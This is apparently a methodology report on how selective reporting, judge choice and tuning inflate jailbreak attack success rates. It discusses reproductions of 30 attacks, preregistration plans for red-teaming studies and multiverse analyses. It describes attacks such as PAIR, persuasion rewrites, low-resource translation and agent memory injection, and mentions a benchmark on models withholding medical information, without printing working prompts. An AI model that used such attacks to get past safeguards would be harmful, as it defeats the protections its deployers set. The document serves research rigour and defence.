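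Low costs make selective reporting worse. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) compares kinds of research by how many defensible choices they offer and how much another run costs. Experiments on people offer many choices, but the expense of recruiting and paying participants limits how many a researcher can try. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave fewer choices. Behavioural experiments on language models offer many choices and are cheap to rerun. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction.

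Like benchmarks, jailbreak studies usually have a fixed list of requests, but researchers can choose the attack prompts, judges and number of attempts as freely as in Vaccaro's experiments. Repeating GCG takes a lot of computation, but changing a template or a judge's instructions may take minutes. Vaccaro adds that readers often can't see such choices, because a paper that reports one prompt need not mention the dozens of earlier drafts.

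### Where selection enters jailbreak studies

The simplest way for selection to affect a reported ASR is through the choice of attack settings. *VERA* (2025) trains a language model to write attack prompts. The paper compares four values of one training parameter, which gave ASRs of 76.5%, 90%, 94% and 87.5%, and uses the value that gave 94%. Comparing settings is normal, and the paper discloses the results. If the same prompts were used to choose the setting and measure the headline ASR, that ASR includes some selection bias. The top three ASRs are close enough that chance could have affected their order.

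Tuning also creates an uneven comparison if the older attack runs at its default settings. Researchers know their own method better than the baseline and have more reason to improve it. Giving the new attack more attempts can add to its advantage. In a neighbouring field, McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve fluid-flow equations. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that 93% of the articles claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and that 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

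Prompts and target models offer more room for selection. Many papers test only part of a benchmark, and if a team tries several subsets and keeps the one on which its attack does best, this inflates the success rate in the same way as picking the best configuration. The choice of models can matter even more. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) tested 30 attacks on ten models with one judge. One attack succeeded on none of the requests to GPT-OSS-120B, 94% of those to GPT-5.1 and all of those to Qwen3-14B. Another attack's success rate ranged from 2% to 100% across models. Researchers could make either attack look nearly useless or nearly perfect by choosing which models to include.

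A team can also stop testing when the result looks good. Suppose it compares two equally effective attacks, checks for significance after every 50 prompts, and stops at the first significant result or at 250 prompts. These five checks raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%. Stopping early is legitimate if the team sets the stopping rule in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each check.

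Readers are least likely to notice the omission of attacks that researchers tried and abandoned. A researcher who tries ten ideas and publishes only the one that works has selected the best of ten, even if the published experiment was sound. This selection exaggerates the published estimate, and low power exaggerates it further. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, warns that failed attacks, the amount of tuning required and unsuccessful replications may never be published, but it does not measure how often this happens.

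An existence proof needs only one working attack, so leaving out failures does not weaken it. But omitting them misleads anyone who uses published attack success rates to estimate how vulnerable models usually are, or how much attacks improve from year to year.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

If selection had greatly inflated published ASRs, repeating the experiments should usually give lower ones. Fang and colleagues' reproductions of 30 attacks give some direct evidence on this. In their system, one language model reads the paper and writes a detailed plan of the attack, a second writes the program, and a third checks the program against the plan line by line. For 22 of the 30 attacks, the models could also consult the original code.

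Fang and colleagues then ran each attack on one target model with the paper's own dataset, settings and, where practical, judge. The reproduced ASRs were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but positive and negative differences largely cancel in this average. The mean absolute difference was 5.7 points, and six attacks differed by more than 10 points. The differences ranged from 16 points below the published ASR to 20 points above it.

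A typical gap of this size does not suggest that the reproductions were poor. If an attack has a true success rate of 85%, two independent tests with 50 prompts each would differ by about 5.7 percentage points on average by chance alone.

Going by the rates Fang and colleagues list, the half of the attacks with published ASRs above 90% scored about 3 points lower on average when retested. The other half scored nearly 4 points higher, so the overall average obscures both changes. Selecting lucky results would make high scores fall on a second test, but so would any random error, since a rate close to 100% has little room to rise. The pattern is compatible with modest inflation among the highest published rates but does not establish it.

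The reproductions were not blind to the published ASRs. When a reproduced ASR fell more than 10 points below the published one, the system started an extra round of repairs. It instructed another language model to write notes that "explain why ASR may be lower than the paper" and to change the code based on them. The system kept the new version unless its ASR was lower than before. It had no such check for ASRs that came out too high. The largest overshoot, 20 points, stayed in the results. Fang and colleagues attribute it partly to more reliable retries, which means that the rebuilt attack differed slightly from the original.

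This is an automated form of the one-sided debugging described above. The extra round ran for six attacks, improved five of them, and reduced the mean shortfall of the six from 16.2 points to 7.6. Its effect on the overall average was limited, since without it the mean deviation across all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26. The model that made the repairs could not run the code and had only one try, so it could not adjust the attack by trial and error until the numbers matched. Still, the average is near zero partly because the rule acted only on low results.

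Fang and colleagues also show how much detail papers leave out. For five of the attacks, they compared a version built from the paper's text alone with one built from the text and the original code. The mean ASR was 66.5% from text alone and 86.3% with the code, while the papers had reported 77.0%. One attack rose from about 51% to 100%. It is not surprising that the mean with code exceeded the published mean, because the five included the attacks with the largest gains in the main reproduction. The difference between the two rebuilt versions is more informative, because it suggests that a team rebuilding an older attack as its baseline from the paper alone may get a much weaker attack than the original.

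Even a perfect reproduction would not validate an ASR. Fang and colleagues matched each paper's model, prompts, settings and judging rule, so they repeated any choices that might have been selected because they raised the ASR. If the original team chose a configuration because it suited 50 particular prompts, it will suit them again, so a second run on those prompts can reveal luck in the random draws but not in the match between configuration and prompts. A judge that accepts useless answers will accept them again, and a best-of-50 ASR will be high again if the attack gets 50 attempts. The reproduction also cannot reveal a weak baseline, because it tests only the new attack.

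If many of the published rates were fabricated or came from a rare lucky run, most of the reproductions should have fallen far short, and they did not. To test for the other kinds of selection, researchers would have to run the published configurations on new prompts, use a judge checked against human labels, and tune the baselines with equal effort.

### What audits have measured

No audit appears to have measured selective reporting in jailbreak research, but existing audits have measured related problems. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models in security research, published in 2023 and 2024, for nine common pitfalls in data collection, model training, prompting and evaluation. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers explicitly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. This suggests that authors often overlook or omit weaknesses in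 their methods, but the audit did not measure how many results they left out.

Beyer and colleagues write that jailbreak papers rarely report uncertainty, which fits Machado and colleagues' count of missing error bars. *VERA* says in its checklist that it omits error bars because repeating the runs with several seeds "would be too expensive", and adds that many well-known jailbreak papers omit them too. Measuring variation between runs does require that expense. But anyone can calculate an interval for the variation between prompts from the ASR and the number of prompts, without further runs.

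One exception is *Depth, Not Breadth*, which gives bootstrap intervals for its best-of-N results and reports that they are badly calibrated. In a simulation at the study's scale, the intervals contained the true value in only 4% of datasets. The paper also discloses that one condition succeeded on 67 of 100 behaviours before a correction to the experiment, and on 61 and 59 in two runs after it.

An absence of error bars is not evidence of selective reporting. A careful team may run one experiment and report it without an interval, while another may report the best of 20 runs with a correctly calculated interval. Statistical methods for detecting selection in published results would also be of limited use. Jailbreak papers seldom publish test statistics, and *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows that some forms of selective reporting leave no detectable mark on the distribution of published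 test statistics. It also shows that nobody can use those statistics alone to set an upper limit on the damage.

Measuring selection directly would require records of the experiments that researchers ran but did not report. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a record of every attempt. If those records also covered abandoned configurations, readers could count the results from which the headline result was chosen and estimate how much of it was due to luck. Researchers could still omit runs, but this is harder if they have announced their plans beforehand.

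## Preregistration of red-teaming studies

Preregistration fixes part of a study's record in advance, before anyone knows which results will look good.

### How preregistration works

To preregister a study, researchers deposit their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis with a registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which adds a time stamp. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), an early proposal to extend the practice to research on language technology, describes a typical form, in which researchers state whether they have collected any data yet, what they expect to find, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Unforeseen problems often force changes, so researchers follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures. They can also run unplanned analyses if they label them exploratory.

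A time-stamped plan is evidence that the team would have run the same analysis whatever the data showed, as significance tests assume.

Ordinary preregistration does not ensure that a disappointing result is published, because the authors may never write it up and a journal may reject it. Registered Reports address this by splitting peer review into two stages. As Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe, reviewers first assess the research question, methods and analysis plan. If these are good enough, the journal commits to publishing the final paper whether or not the results support the hypotheses, provided the authors follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. After the first stage, authors can make only minor changes, which the editor must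 approve.

### The evidence from psychology

The Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project, the best-known attempt to replicate published psychology studies, found significant results in only 36% of replications, compared with 97% of the original studies. The replications' effects were about half as large as the originals, as Vaccaro recounts. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a larger project, tested 274 claims from 164 papers and replicated 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers. Both projects measured how often findings replicate, but neither shows that preregistration solves the problem of failed replications.

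In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 Registered Reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel et al. consider it plausible that the format reduces publication bias, false positives or both. But a Registered Report combines a fixed plan with early peer review and guaranteed publication, so the gap does not show the effect of a fixed plan alone. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt.

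*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding Registered Reports, with 193 non-preregistered studies on related topics from the same years. The share of positive results was 69% for the preregistered studies and 68% for the others. Average effect sizes were 0.29 and 0.36, a difference that was not significant. Van den Akker and colleagues found no convincing evidence that preregistration prevents selective analysis, although Vaccaro cites the study as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results.

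They do not have convincing evidence against it either. Their 99% interval for the difference is compatible with a positive rate of about 55% to 79% among preregistered studies. For the control papers, they counted nearly every test in a results section, while Scheel and colleagues counted only the first hypothesis. This partly explains why the two studies' rates for ordinary papers differ so much. In a different field, *Brain Association Studies in 2024* found at least one significant result in 81% of preregistered studies and 97% of the others, although only 26 of its 515 studies mentioned a preregistration.

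The preregistered studies differed most clearly from their matched controls in planning. A power analysis appeared in 55% of the preregistered studies and 23% of the controls, and the median sample sizes were 216 and 116, respectively. This may be because more careful researchers are more likely to preregister. Still, most jailbreak studies have small samples and no power analysis, so these improvements would be valuable even if preregistration did nothing to reduce selective reporting.

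A preregistration also has to match the paper that cites it. In 2023, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues reported that 86% of replications of 16 new findings had succeeded, and credited methods that included preregistration. Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the original plan concerned a different question, and that the authors had not preregistered the replicability analyses, although they claimed to have. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), lists the failure to preregister the analyses behind the title, and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". By then other researchers had relied on the result, including in *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists' attitudes to preregistration, which cites the 86% as evidence that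 preregistration works.

Selective reporting is harder to detect when the preregistered plan is vague, because a team can do it without deviating from the plan. Suppose a team registers the hypothesis that its new jailbreak "will outperform existing attacks". With two older attacks, four target models and three judges, it can make 24 comparisons. It could report only the most favorable one and truthfully state that it had followed the plan.

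### What a plan for a jailbreak study would contain

Vaccaro's anchoring experiment shows how many choices researchers have to settle in a preregistration plan. It had 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between an irrelevant number (the anchor) and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The anchoring index is 0 if the anchor has no effect and rises as estimates move towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that all show anchoring and present their agreement as proof that the effect is robust.

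Of the six choices, only the outlier rule concerns the analysis of existing data. The other five change the experiment, so part of the spread in results is a real difference between models or questions. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing a combination because of its result, but a single registered combination supports only a narrow claim.

In Vaccaro's preregistration template for experiments with AI agents, researchers record the exact model version, the generation settings, and every prompt word for word. They specify the judge's version and instructions and decide how to handle refused or malformed responses. They also separate hypothesis tests from exploration, disclose their pilot work, state what they will share, and confirm that data collection has not begun.

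Suppose a team has developed a new attack on an open-weight model and expects it to beat PAIR by ten percentage points. The plan, adapted to this study, might read as follows.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Name and hash of the model file; system prompt, chat template, number format and temperature |
| Prompt set | 240 harmful requests not used in development, one for each distinct behaviour, listed by identifier |
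| Attempt budget | 30 target calls per request for each attack, counting refusals |
| Stopping rule | All 240 requests, with no significance test before the last |
| Judge and threshold | A fixed version of StrongREJECT that neither attack uses in its search; success at a score of 0.5 or more; human labels for a random sample from each attack |
| Primary comparison | Difference in ASR at 30 calls on the same requests; McNemar's test at the 5% level |
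| Power target | 80% for a gap of 10 points, if the attacks disagree on 30% of requests |
| Exclusions | One rerun after a server error; refusals and garbled responses count as failures |
| Pilot history | 14 configurations of each attack, tried on 100 development requests; two earlier ideas abandoned |

The plan should state the judge's cutoff as well as its name. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, found that authors often adopt a definition of success from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt without stating it. The review also compared eight judges on identical responses and found that the choice of judge and cutoff could change the ASR and, in one comparison, which model appeared more robust. When the target is an agent that acts over many steps, researchers also have to decide what the judge will label. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris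 and colleagues (2026) list this unit of analysis, such as a single tool call or a chain of actions, among the choices that can make such findings irreproducible. Their software uses a fixed set of labels that the analyst defines in advance.

Exclusions need more care in jailbreak research than in most experiments on language models, because a refusal is a result, not missing data. If an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 requests and produces garbled text on another 30, its attack success rate is 40% when the team counts garbled text as failure and 57% when it leaves those requests out. Either rule might be defensible for some purpose, but the team should choose one before it knows which attack produces more garbled text.

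The pilot history lets readers see whether the older attack received as much tuning as the new one, and how many ideas the team discarded. Trying 14 configurations during development does not inflate the final ASR, because the 240 test requests are new. Vaccaro doesn't treat a long pilot phase as misconduct, since researchers often have to develop prompts by trial and error.

### Exploring first and confirming later

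Preregistration is useful when a red team wants to claim that an attack works 60% of the time, or more often than an older one. Red-teamers can't preregister the discovery of a new attack, because they find attacks by following hunches and would find few if they had to specify each attempt beforehand. They also don't need a plan to show that an attack can work, since one success is enough.

The usual approach is to explore freely and then confirm the findings on new data. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in code, separates development data from test data and fixes the hypotheses for its confirmatory phases in advance. The stated reason is that researchers can vary prompts without limit. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which studies safety in groups of interacting models, includes an experiment that began with an exploratory stage, after which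 the researchers submitted the plan to OSF before starting the confirmatory stage.

Holding out prompts for a confirmatory test is difficult in jailbreak research because prompts are in short supply. AdvBench has only 58 distinct behaviours, so splitting it would leave too few for a test with reasonable power. Once a team has run its confirmatory test, it also cannot treat those prompts as new in the next one. Holding out prompts also does not correct the errors of a faulty judge.

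Preregistration has a more basic weakness here because the benchmarks and models are already public. A team could run the whole study in an afternoon, see that its attack wins, and then register the plan. Vaccaro's safeguards against this are the pilot history and the signed statement that data collection has not begun. A dishonest team can lie in both, but the lie is then in writing and someone may later expose it.

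Low costs have also led some researchers to doubt that preregistration is worthwhile. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues (2023), who see little benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that low costs are a reason for more constraint. Horton and colleagues' objection would be stronger if other researchers routinely reran published studies with different settings, but few have the time. Sharing code does not remove the problem, because others can repeat the final experiment but cannot see the earlier versions.

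### Attackers who adapt

A preregistration plan can specify the procedure an adaptive attacker will follow, though not the exact messages. For an automated attack such as PAIR, the plan should specify the code, the attacker's language model, the random seeds, the number of calls to the target model and the stopping rule. Any prompts the algorithm then produces are consistent with the plan.

For human red-teamers, the plan would fix the number of testers, how the team recruits them, the hours and access each one gets, the goals they pursue, and the definition of success. Testers could still try whatever seems promising, but the team could not extend an unsuccessful campaign by a week or decide afterwards that a partial answer counts as success.

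Some studies need to change their design partway through, which Vaccaro allows if the plan states the rule for doing so. In one example, researchers increase the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%. Similarly, a team comparing two jailbreaks could plan to switch to harder requests if both attacks succeed on more than 90% of the pilot set, because success rates that high leave little room for a difference.

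Researchers do not always follow their registered rules. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tests attacks on the stored memory of AI agents and has 12 registered primary comparisons. The researchers planned to replace any model whose attack success rate in one condition was below 10%. Both models fell below that limit in an early round of data collection, at 0% and 0.9%. The paper discloses five departures from the plan, the first of which concerns this replacement rule. Readers can judge whether the change was reasonable only because the rule was registered.

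### Models that change

A company can update or withdraw a hosted model between registration and data collection. A dated version identifier helps, but Vaccaro warns that behaviour may change even under a fixed identifier, and advises researchers to record access dates and archive all inputs and outputs. If the model is open-weight, researchers can confirm that it has not changed by checking the file's hash.

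Dated amendments can handle planned and unplanned changes to a preregistration. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) registered a forecast of GPT-5.4 Thinking's behaviour on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. On 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, the researchers filed a new version with different predictions but the same hypotheses and statistical tests. They later found an error in the registered figures for a rival method and disclosed the correction, which made their own method look worse by comparison.

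Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their experiment on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Nobody can secretly test a model that does not exist yet, so this protection against p-hacking does not depend on the researchers' honesty.

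The study tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, a model judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by people or by AI. In the second, it compared the calories in two days of a person's food diary, where the second day was no lower on average. The study tried 11 configurations on 20 models and counted a "hack" whenever a configuration produced a false effect above a set threshold. The hack failed on the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. In the preregistered part of the study, six of seven hacks failed.

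The result for the food diaries is weaker than it looks. The threshold was 53% of 100 comparisons, and the true rate was about 50%. A model that answered by coin toss would reach 53% about 31% of the time, and 69% of those apparent hacks would disappear on the next model by chance. Real models do not answer at random, and Thomas and colleagues also report results for other thresholds. But if a hack fails to carry over to another model, that is not by itself evidence that the configuration exploited a particular model.

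When researchers apply the protocol to jailbreaks, an attack may also fail on the next model because the developer has fixed the weakness, even if the original result was sound. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, show that the best attack can differ between models even without a fix. They compared small models that differed only in the random seeds used for pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) and later safety training. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on another in only 27% of pairs. Among pairs that shared a pretraining run, it was 67%. Testing on a future model therefore suits a claim that an attack works on language models in general, but researchers making a claim about one existing model have to test that model.

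### Plans that have to stay secret

A public plan that describes an unpatched attack could help people misuse it or prompt the developer to block it before the study begins. Registries partly solve this problem by letting researchers keep a plan under embargo and release it later, with a time stamp from the date of deposit.

A hash, a short code that software computes from a file, gives similar protection because any change to the file produces a different code. A team could put the hash of its attack prompts in a public plan without revealing the prompts, and later show the file to a reviewer, who can confirm that it has not changed. However, the hash needs an outside time stamp. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists hashes and file times for its 16 planning documents, but the times come from the researchers' own computer, so the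 paper offers the list "as a record, not as proof".

Secrecy also prevents readers from checking safety claims after publication. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (May 2026), proposed rules for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Authors would list each safety claim about a highly capable model, with its scope and the materials needed to evaluate it. By default, they would publish the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version. If publication would create a serious risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the materials instead. If that were also impossible, authors could mention the result but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

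The rules would cover a jailbreak study only if it used its results for such an argument, for example to show that a safeguard is adequate. An ASR reported only as a measurement would be exempt. The proposal also concerns reproducibility, not preregistration, so reviewers could confirm the final result without learning what else the researchers had tried. But the confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe could examine an embargoed plan as easily as prompts.

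### Preregistered studies so far

There appears to be no preregistered study that introduces a new jailbreak and compares it with older ones. Some related studies have been preregistered, with mixed adherence. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that withhold medical information, has a plan on OSF and a table comparing each registered test with what the researchers did. They had planned a structured evaluation of every response in the main phase, but completed one for only 245 of the 3,600 responses. They also did not run a registered check of the judge against physicians.

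The study by Chang and colleagues is the closest to an ordinary jailbreak evaluation. It tests small models with published jailbreak prompts and proposes no new attack. They trained 150 models on 25 sets of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs for each set, and collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 prompts. For each pair of models, they calculated how closely the per-prompt refusal rates agreed.

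Their main finding contradicts their registered prediction that the choice of data would matter at least as much as the pretraining run. Models from the same run had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and different data lowered it only to 0.779. A reader who saw only the final paper might have assumed that the authors had expected this. They also predicted that the effect of the run would shrink steadily as models grew, and it did not.

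A registered analysis can still be badly designed. Chang and colleagues predicted that when two attack templates differed by 2 to 5 points in average success, their order would often reverse between pretraining runs, and at least twice as often as between models from the same run. The reversal rates, 58.5% and 18.6%, fit the prediction. But they had grouped the templates by an average that included both models being compared, which inflated the first rate. When they grouped templates by the gap on one model instead, the rates were 43.4% and 29.3%, and the ratio fell from 3.1 to 1.5. They report both versions, as researchers should when they discover a flaw in a registered analysis.

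The paper also lists 11 changes made after registration and 11 kinds of analysis that the authors chose after seeing data. In one case, the plan required them to stop and investigate if their safety training failed to match a published model closely enough. The check failed, and they began training more models before finding the cause. They do not name a public registry in the main text or in the appendix on preregistration, so readers have to trust them about when they wrote the predictions.

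## Multiverse analysis of jailbreak results

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all the reasonable combinations of choices and report every result. This shows whether another reasonable combination would have given a different answer, which a preregistered plan cannot show.

### How the method works

Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, demonstrated the method on a 2013 study by Durante and colleagues, which reported that single women were less religious at the fertile stage of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. To get this result from the raw answers, Durante's team had to decide which days count as fertile, which women to exclude, and whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" is single.

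Steegen et al. listed five such decisions and took the alternatives, where possible, from the same researchers' other papers. This gave 180 combinations, or 120 after they removed the inconsistent ones. They built a dataset for each combination and ran the same test on all of them. The published p-value was 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 combinations (about 6%) gave a p-value below 0.05. If there were no effect, chance alone would produce 5% on average. In a second, larger study, 88 of 210 combinations were significant.

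The next step is to find out which decisions affect the results. In the second study, most combinations that counted the ambiguous "dating" group as being in a relationship gave non-significant results. A clearer question about relationship status would have removed that decision and cut the first study's combinations from 120 to 40. Steegen et al. call removing decisions this way "deflating" the multiverse. Preregistration cannot do it, they write, because an arbitrary choice is still arbitrary when researchers make it in advance.

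Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, developed the specification curve, a method closely related to multiverse analysis. It plots the estimates from different reasonable ways of testing a claim, ordered from smallest to largest, with marks below each one showing the choices behind it. *Specification Curve* (2015), a working paper for the method they published in 2020, reanalysed a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 had the predicted sign, but only 37 were significant.

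Simonsohn and colleagues then tested all 1,728 analyses jointly. They shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and ran every analysis on each shuffled dataset. In 425 of the 500 datasets, at least 37 analyses were significant, so the joint p-value is 0.85 and the original result is unremarkable.

The joint test is necessary because the analyses share the same data and tend to agree even when there is no effect. In a second example, about racial discrimination in hiring, applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls in all 90 specifications. That agreement alone had a p-value of 0.125. The convincing evidence was that 85 of the 90 results were significant, which almost never happened in the shuffled data.

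### One comparison under three judges and three models

The main results of Nguyen and colleagues form a small multiverse. They ran eight attacks on three models with the same 50 requests and scored the results with three judges. One claim to examine is that persuasive prompts beat translation into low-resource languages, the attack described at the start of this report. The persuasion attack uses a language model to rewrite each request with five persuasion techniques. The two attacks got a similar number of responses per request, five for persuasion and four for translation.

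| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 26% vs. 92% | 92% vs. 100% | 68% vs. 96% | 62.0% vs. 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 0% vs. 50% | 18% vs. 80% | 2% vs. 58% | 6.7% vs. 62.7% |
| Language model with StrongREJECT criteria | **22%** vs. 2% | **100%** vs. 6% | **36%** vs. 0% | **52.7%** vs. 2.7% |

Each cell gives the ASR for persuasion first and translation second, with persuasion in bold where it wins. The claim holds in three of the nine combinations of judge and model, all in the bottom row. Changing the model never changes the winner, but switching from either of the first two judges to the third always does. Differences between judges account for about 80% of the variation among the nine gaps, differences between models for about 10%, and particular pairings of judge and model for the other 10%. The model mainly affects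 the size of the gap, which ranges from 20 to 94 points in the bottom row.

The chance selection of requests cannot explain this pattern. Eight of the nine gaps are significant in a paired test, even under the least favourable assumption about which requests each attack succeeded on. The exception is Vicuna under the keyword rule, where translation succeeded on all 50 requests and persuasion on 46, for an exact p-value of 0.125. These tests do not account for variation between complete runs.

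The three rows also differ in how they choose among several responses. The keyword rule passes a request if any response passes. For the classifier, a separate model selects one response to score, while the language-model judge scores every response and keeps the highest score. Differences between the published rates could therefore come from how responses are judged, how they are selected, or both.

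A check by Nguyen and colleagues helps to explain the disagreement. They read the 50 translated responses from Vicuna that the selection model had passed to the classifier, and found that 31 only restated the request in English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those successes were restatements. Removing them would leave up to 19 successes, or 38%, compared with 18% for persuasion under the same classifier. The classifier is therefore unreliable on translated text, but removing these errors does not reverse its ranking.

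The third judge has weaknesses too. It uses Qwen3-30B, which also generated the persuasive prompts, and nobody has measured the judge's accuracy on these responses. It gave full marks to persuasion on all 50 requests to Vicuna, although the keyword rule found refusal phrases in every response to four of them. However, an author's informal review of a different experiment mostly agreed with the judge's verdicts. Persuasion probably does produce more useful answers than translation, but confirming this would require human labels for both attacks.

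In the full table, six of the eight attacks have the highest ASR, alone or tied, in at least one of the nine combinations. A team that wanted a favourable result for any of these six could report a combination in which no other attack has a higher ASR.

Some comparisons in the table never reverse. The in-context attack puts 20 examples of harmful questions and answers before the request. Persuasion beats it in eight of the nine combinations and ties with it at zero in the other. But persuasion had five responses per request and the in-context attack had one. A multiverse analysis cannot reveal a fault that all its analyses share, such as this unequal number of responses.

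### Which choices belong together

Counting results across a multiverse makes sense only if the analyses are equally good answers to the same question. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that a few bad options can produce many more bad analyses than good ones. Five decisions with two options each give 32 combinations. If one option is better for each decision, only one combination (3%) uses the better option every time.

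Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated the danger with simulated data on inflammation and depression, in which the true effect was 0.20. A mechanical multiverse crossed 19 ways of measuring inflammation with 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. The median of its 1,216 estimates was 0.01, and only 27% were significant, so a reader would probably conclude that there was no effect. When they kept only the specifications they could justify, six remained. All six were significant, and their median was 0.15, about what the true effect should produce when measured imperfectly.

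The six specifications depended on a correct assumption about whether fatigue causes depression or results from it. Under the opposite assumption, another six gave a median of −0.02. Careful selection therefore reduced 1,216 unclear results to two clear ones, but the simulated data could not show which assumption was right, so choosing between the two results would take outside evidence.

Del Giudice and Gangestad describe three ways options can fail to be equivalent. The options may measure the same thing with different accuracy, estimate different effects, or differ in statistical power. Their framework suggests treating common choices in jailbreak studies as follows.

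| Choice | Relation between the options | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds, or judges with similar error rates on human-labelled responses | Practically equivalent | Put them in the same multiverse |
| Keyword rule or validated judge, when success means useful help | One is clearly worse | Leave out the worse one |
| One response or best of 50; non-refusal or useful help | Different questions | Run separate multiverses |
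| Two cutoffs for a judge's score, with no evidence for either | Uncertain | Report the results for each separately |

The third row of this table is the main limit on multiverse analysis of ASRs, because many choices in jailbreak research change the estimand. If an attack has a one-shot ASR of 20% and a best-of-50 ASR of 61%, the average of about 40% is not the success rate of any attacker. An attack can also be good at avoiding refusals but bad at getting useful help, as translation seems to be, so researchers should not average its rates of non-refusal and useful help either.

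Translation leads persuasion by 13 points on the mean of the nine gaps and by 28 on the median. A joint test would probably find the median significant. Researchers would toss a coin for each request and, if it came up heads, swap the two attacks' results in all nine combinations. They would repeat this shuffle thousands of times and compare the observed median with the shuffled ones. The test would correctly show that the attacks differ, but which attack came out ahead would depend on how many judges of each kind the researchers had included. If they added two more judges that agreed with the one in the bottom row, persuasion would win in nine of 15 combinations instead of three of nine.

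An invalid judge adds no information, however many results it contributes. A judge that labelled responses by tossing a coin would give every attack an expected ASR of 50%. Averaging its results with an accurate judge's would halve the gap between two attacks and make a real difference look fragile.

Leaving judges out also creates a researcher degree of freedom, because a team that dislikes a judge's results could call the judge invalid. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers have to justify each exclusion with evidence or theory. Exclusions are easier to justify for jailbreak judges than for most choices in psychology, because researchers can measure each judge's error rates against a sample of responses labeled by people. A team can also preregister the accuracy required to include a judge. For choices that evidence can't settle, *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes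 asking outside researchers to supply the options, so that the original team cannot add or omit analyses selectively.

### The dispute over what a multiverse is for

Methodologists disagree about how much a multiverse can prove. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, distinguishes three uses: criticising a study, persuading readers that a result is robust, and working out the right answer when the best analysis is uncertain. It treats the multiverse in Steegen et al. (2016), which Gelman co-wrote, mainly as criticism. That multiverse showed what one group of researchers might have reported, so it made sense to take the analysis options from that group's own papers.

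A multiverse analysis can persuade readers only if they accept the list of analyses it includes. Rohrer and colleagues give the example of Orben and Przybylski, who used specification curves to argue that digital technology has little association with teenagers' well-being. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of their analytic choices, built another curve from the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

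The most contentious use of a multiverse is to find the right answer. One problem is what Rohrer and colleagues, following Hall and colleagues, call the "illusion of probability". Readers tend to take the most common result as the most likely to be true, but its frequency depends on which options the researchers listed. Translation wins in six of nine combinations because two of the three judges favour it, so six out of nine is not the probability that translation is the better attack.

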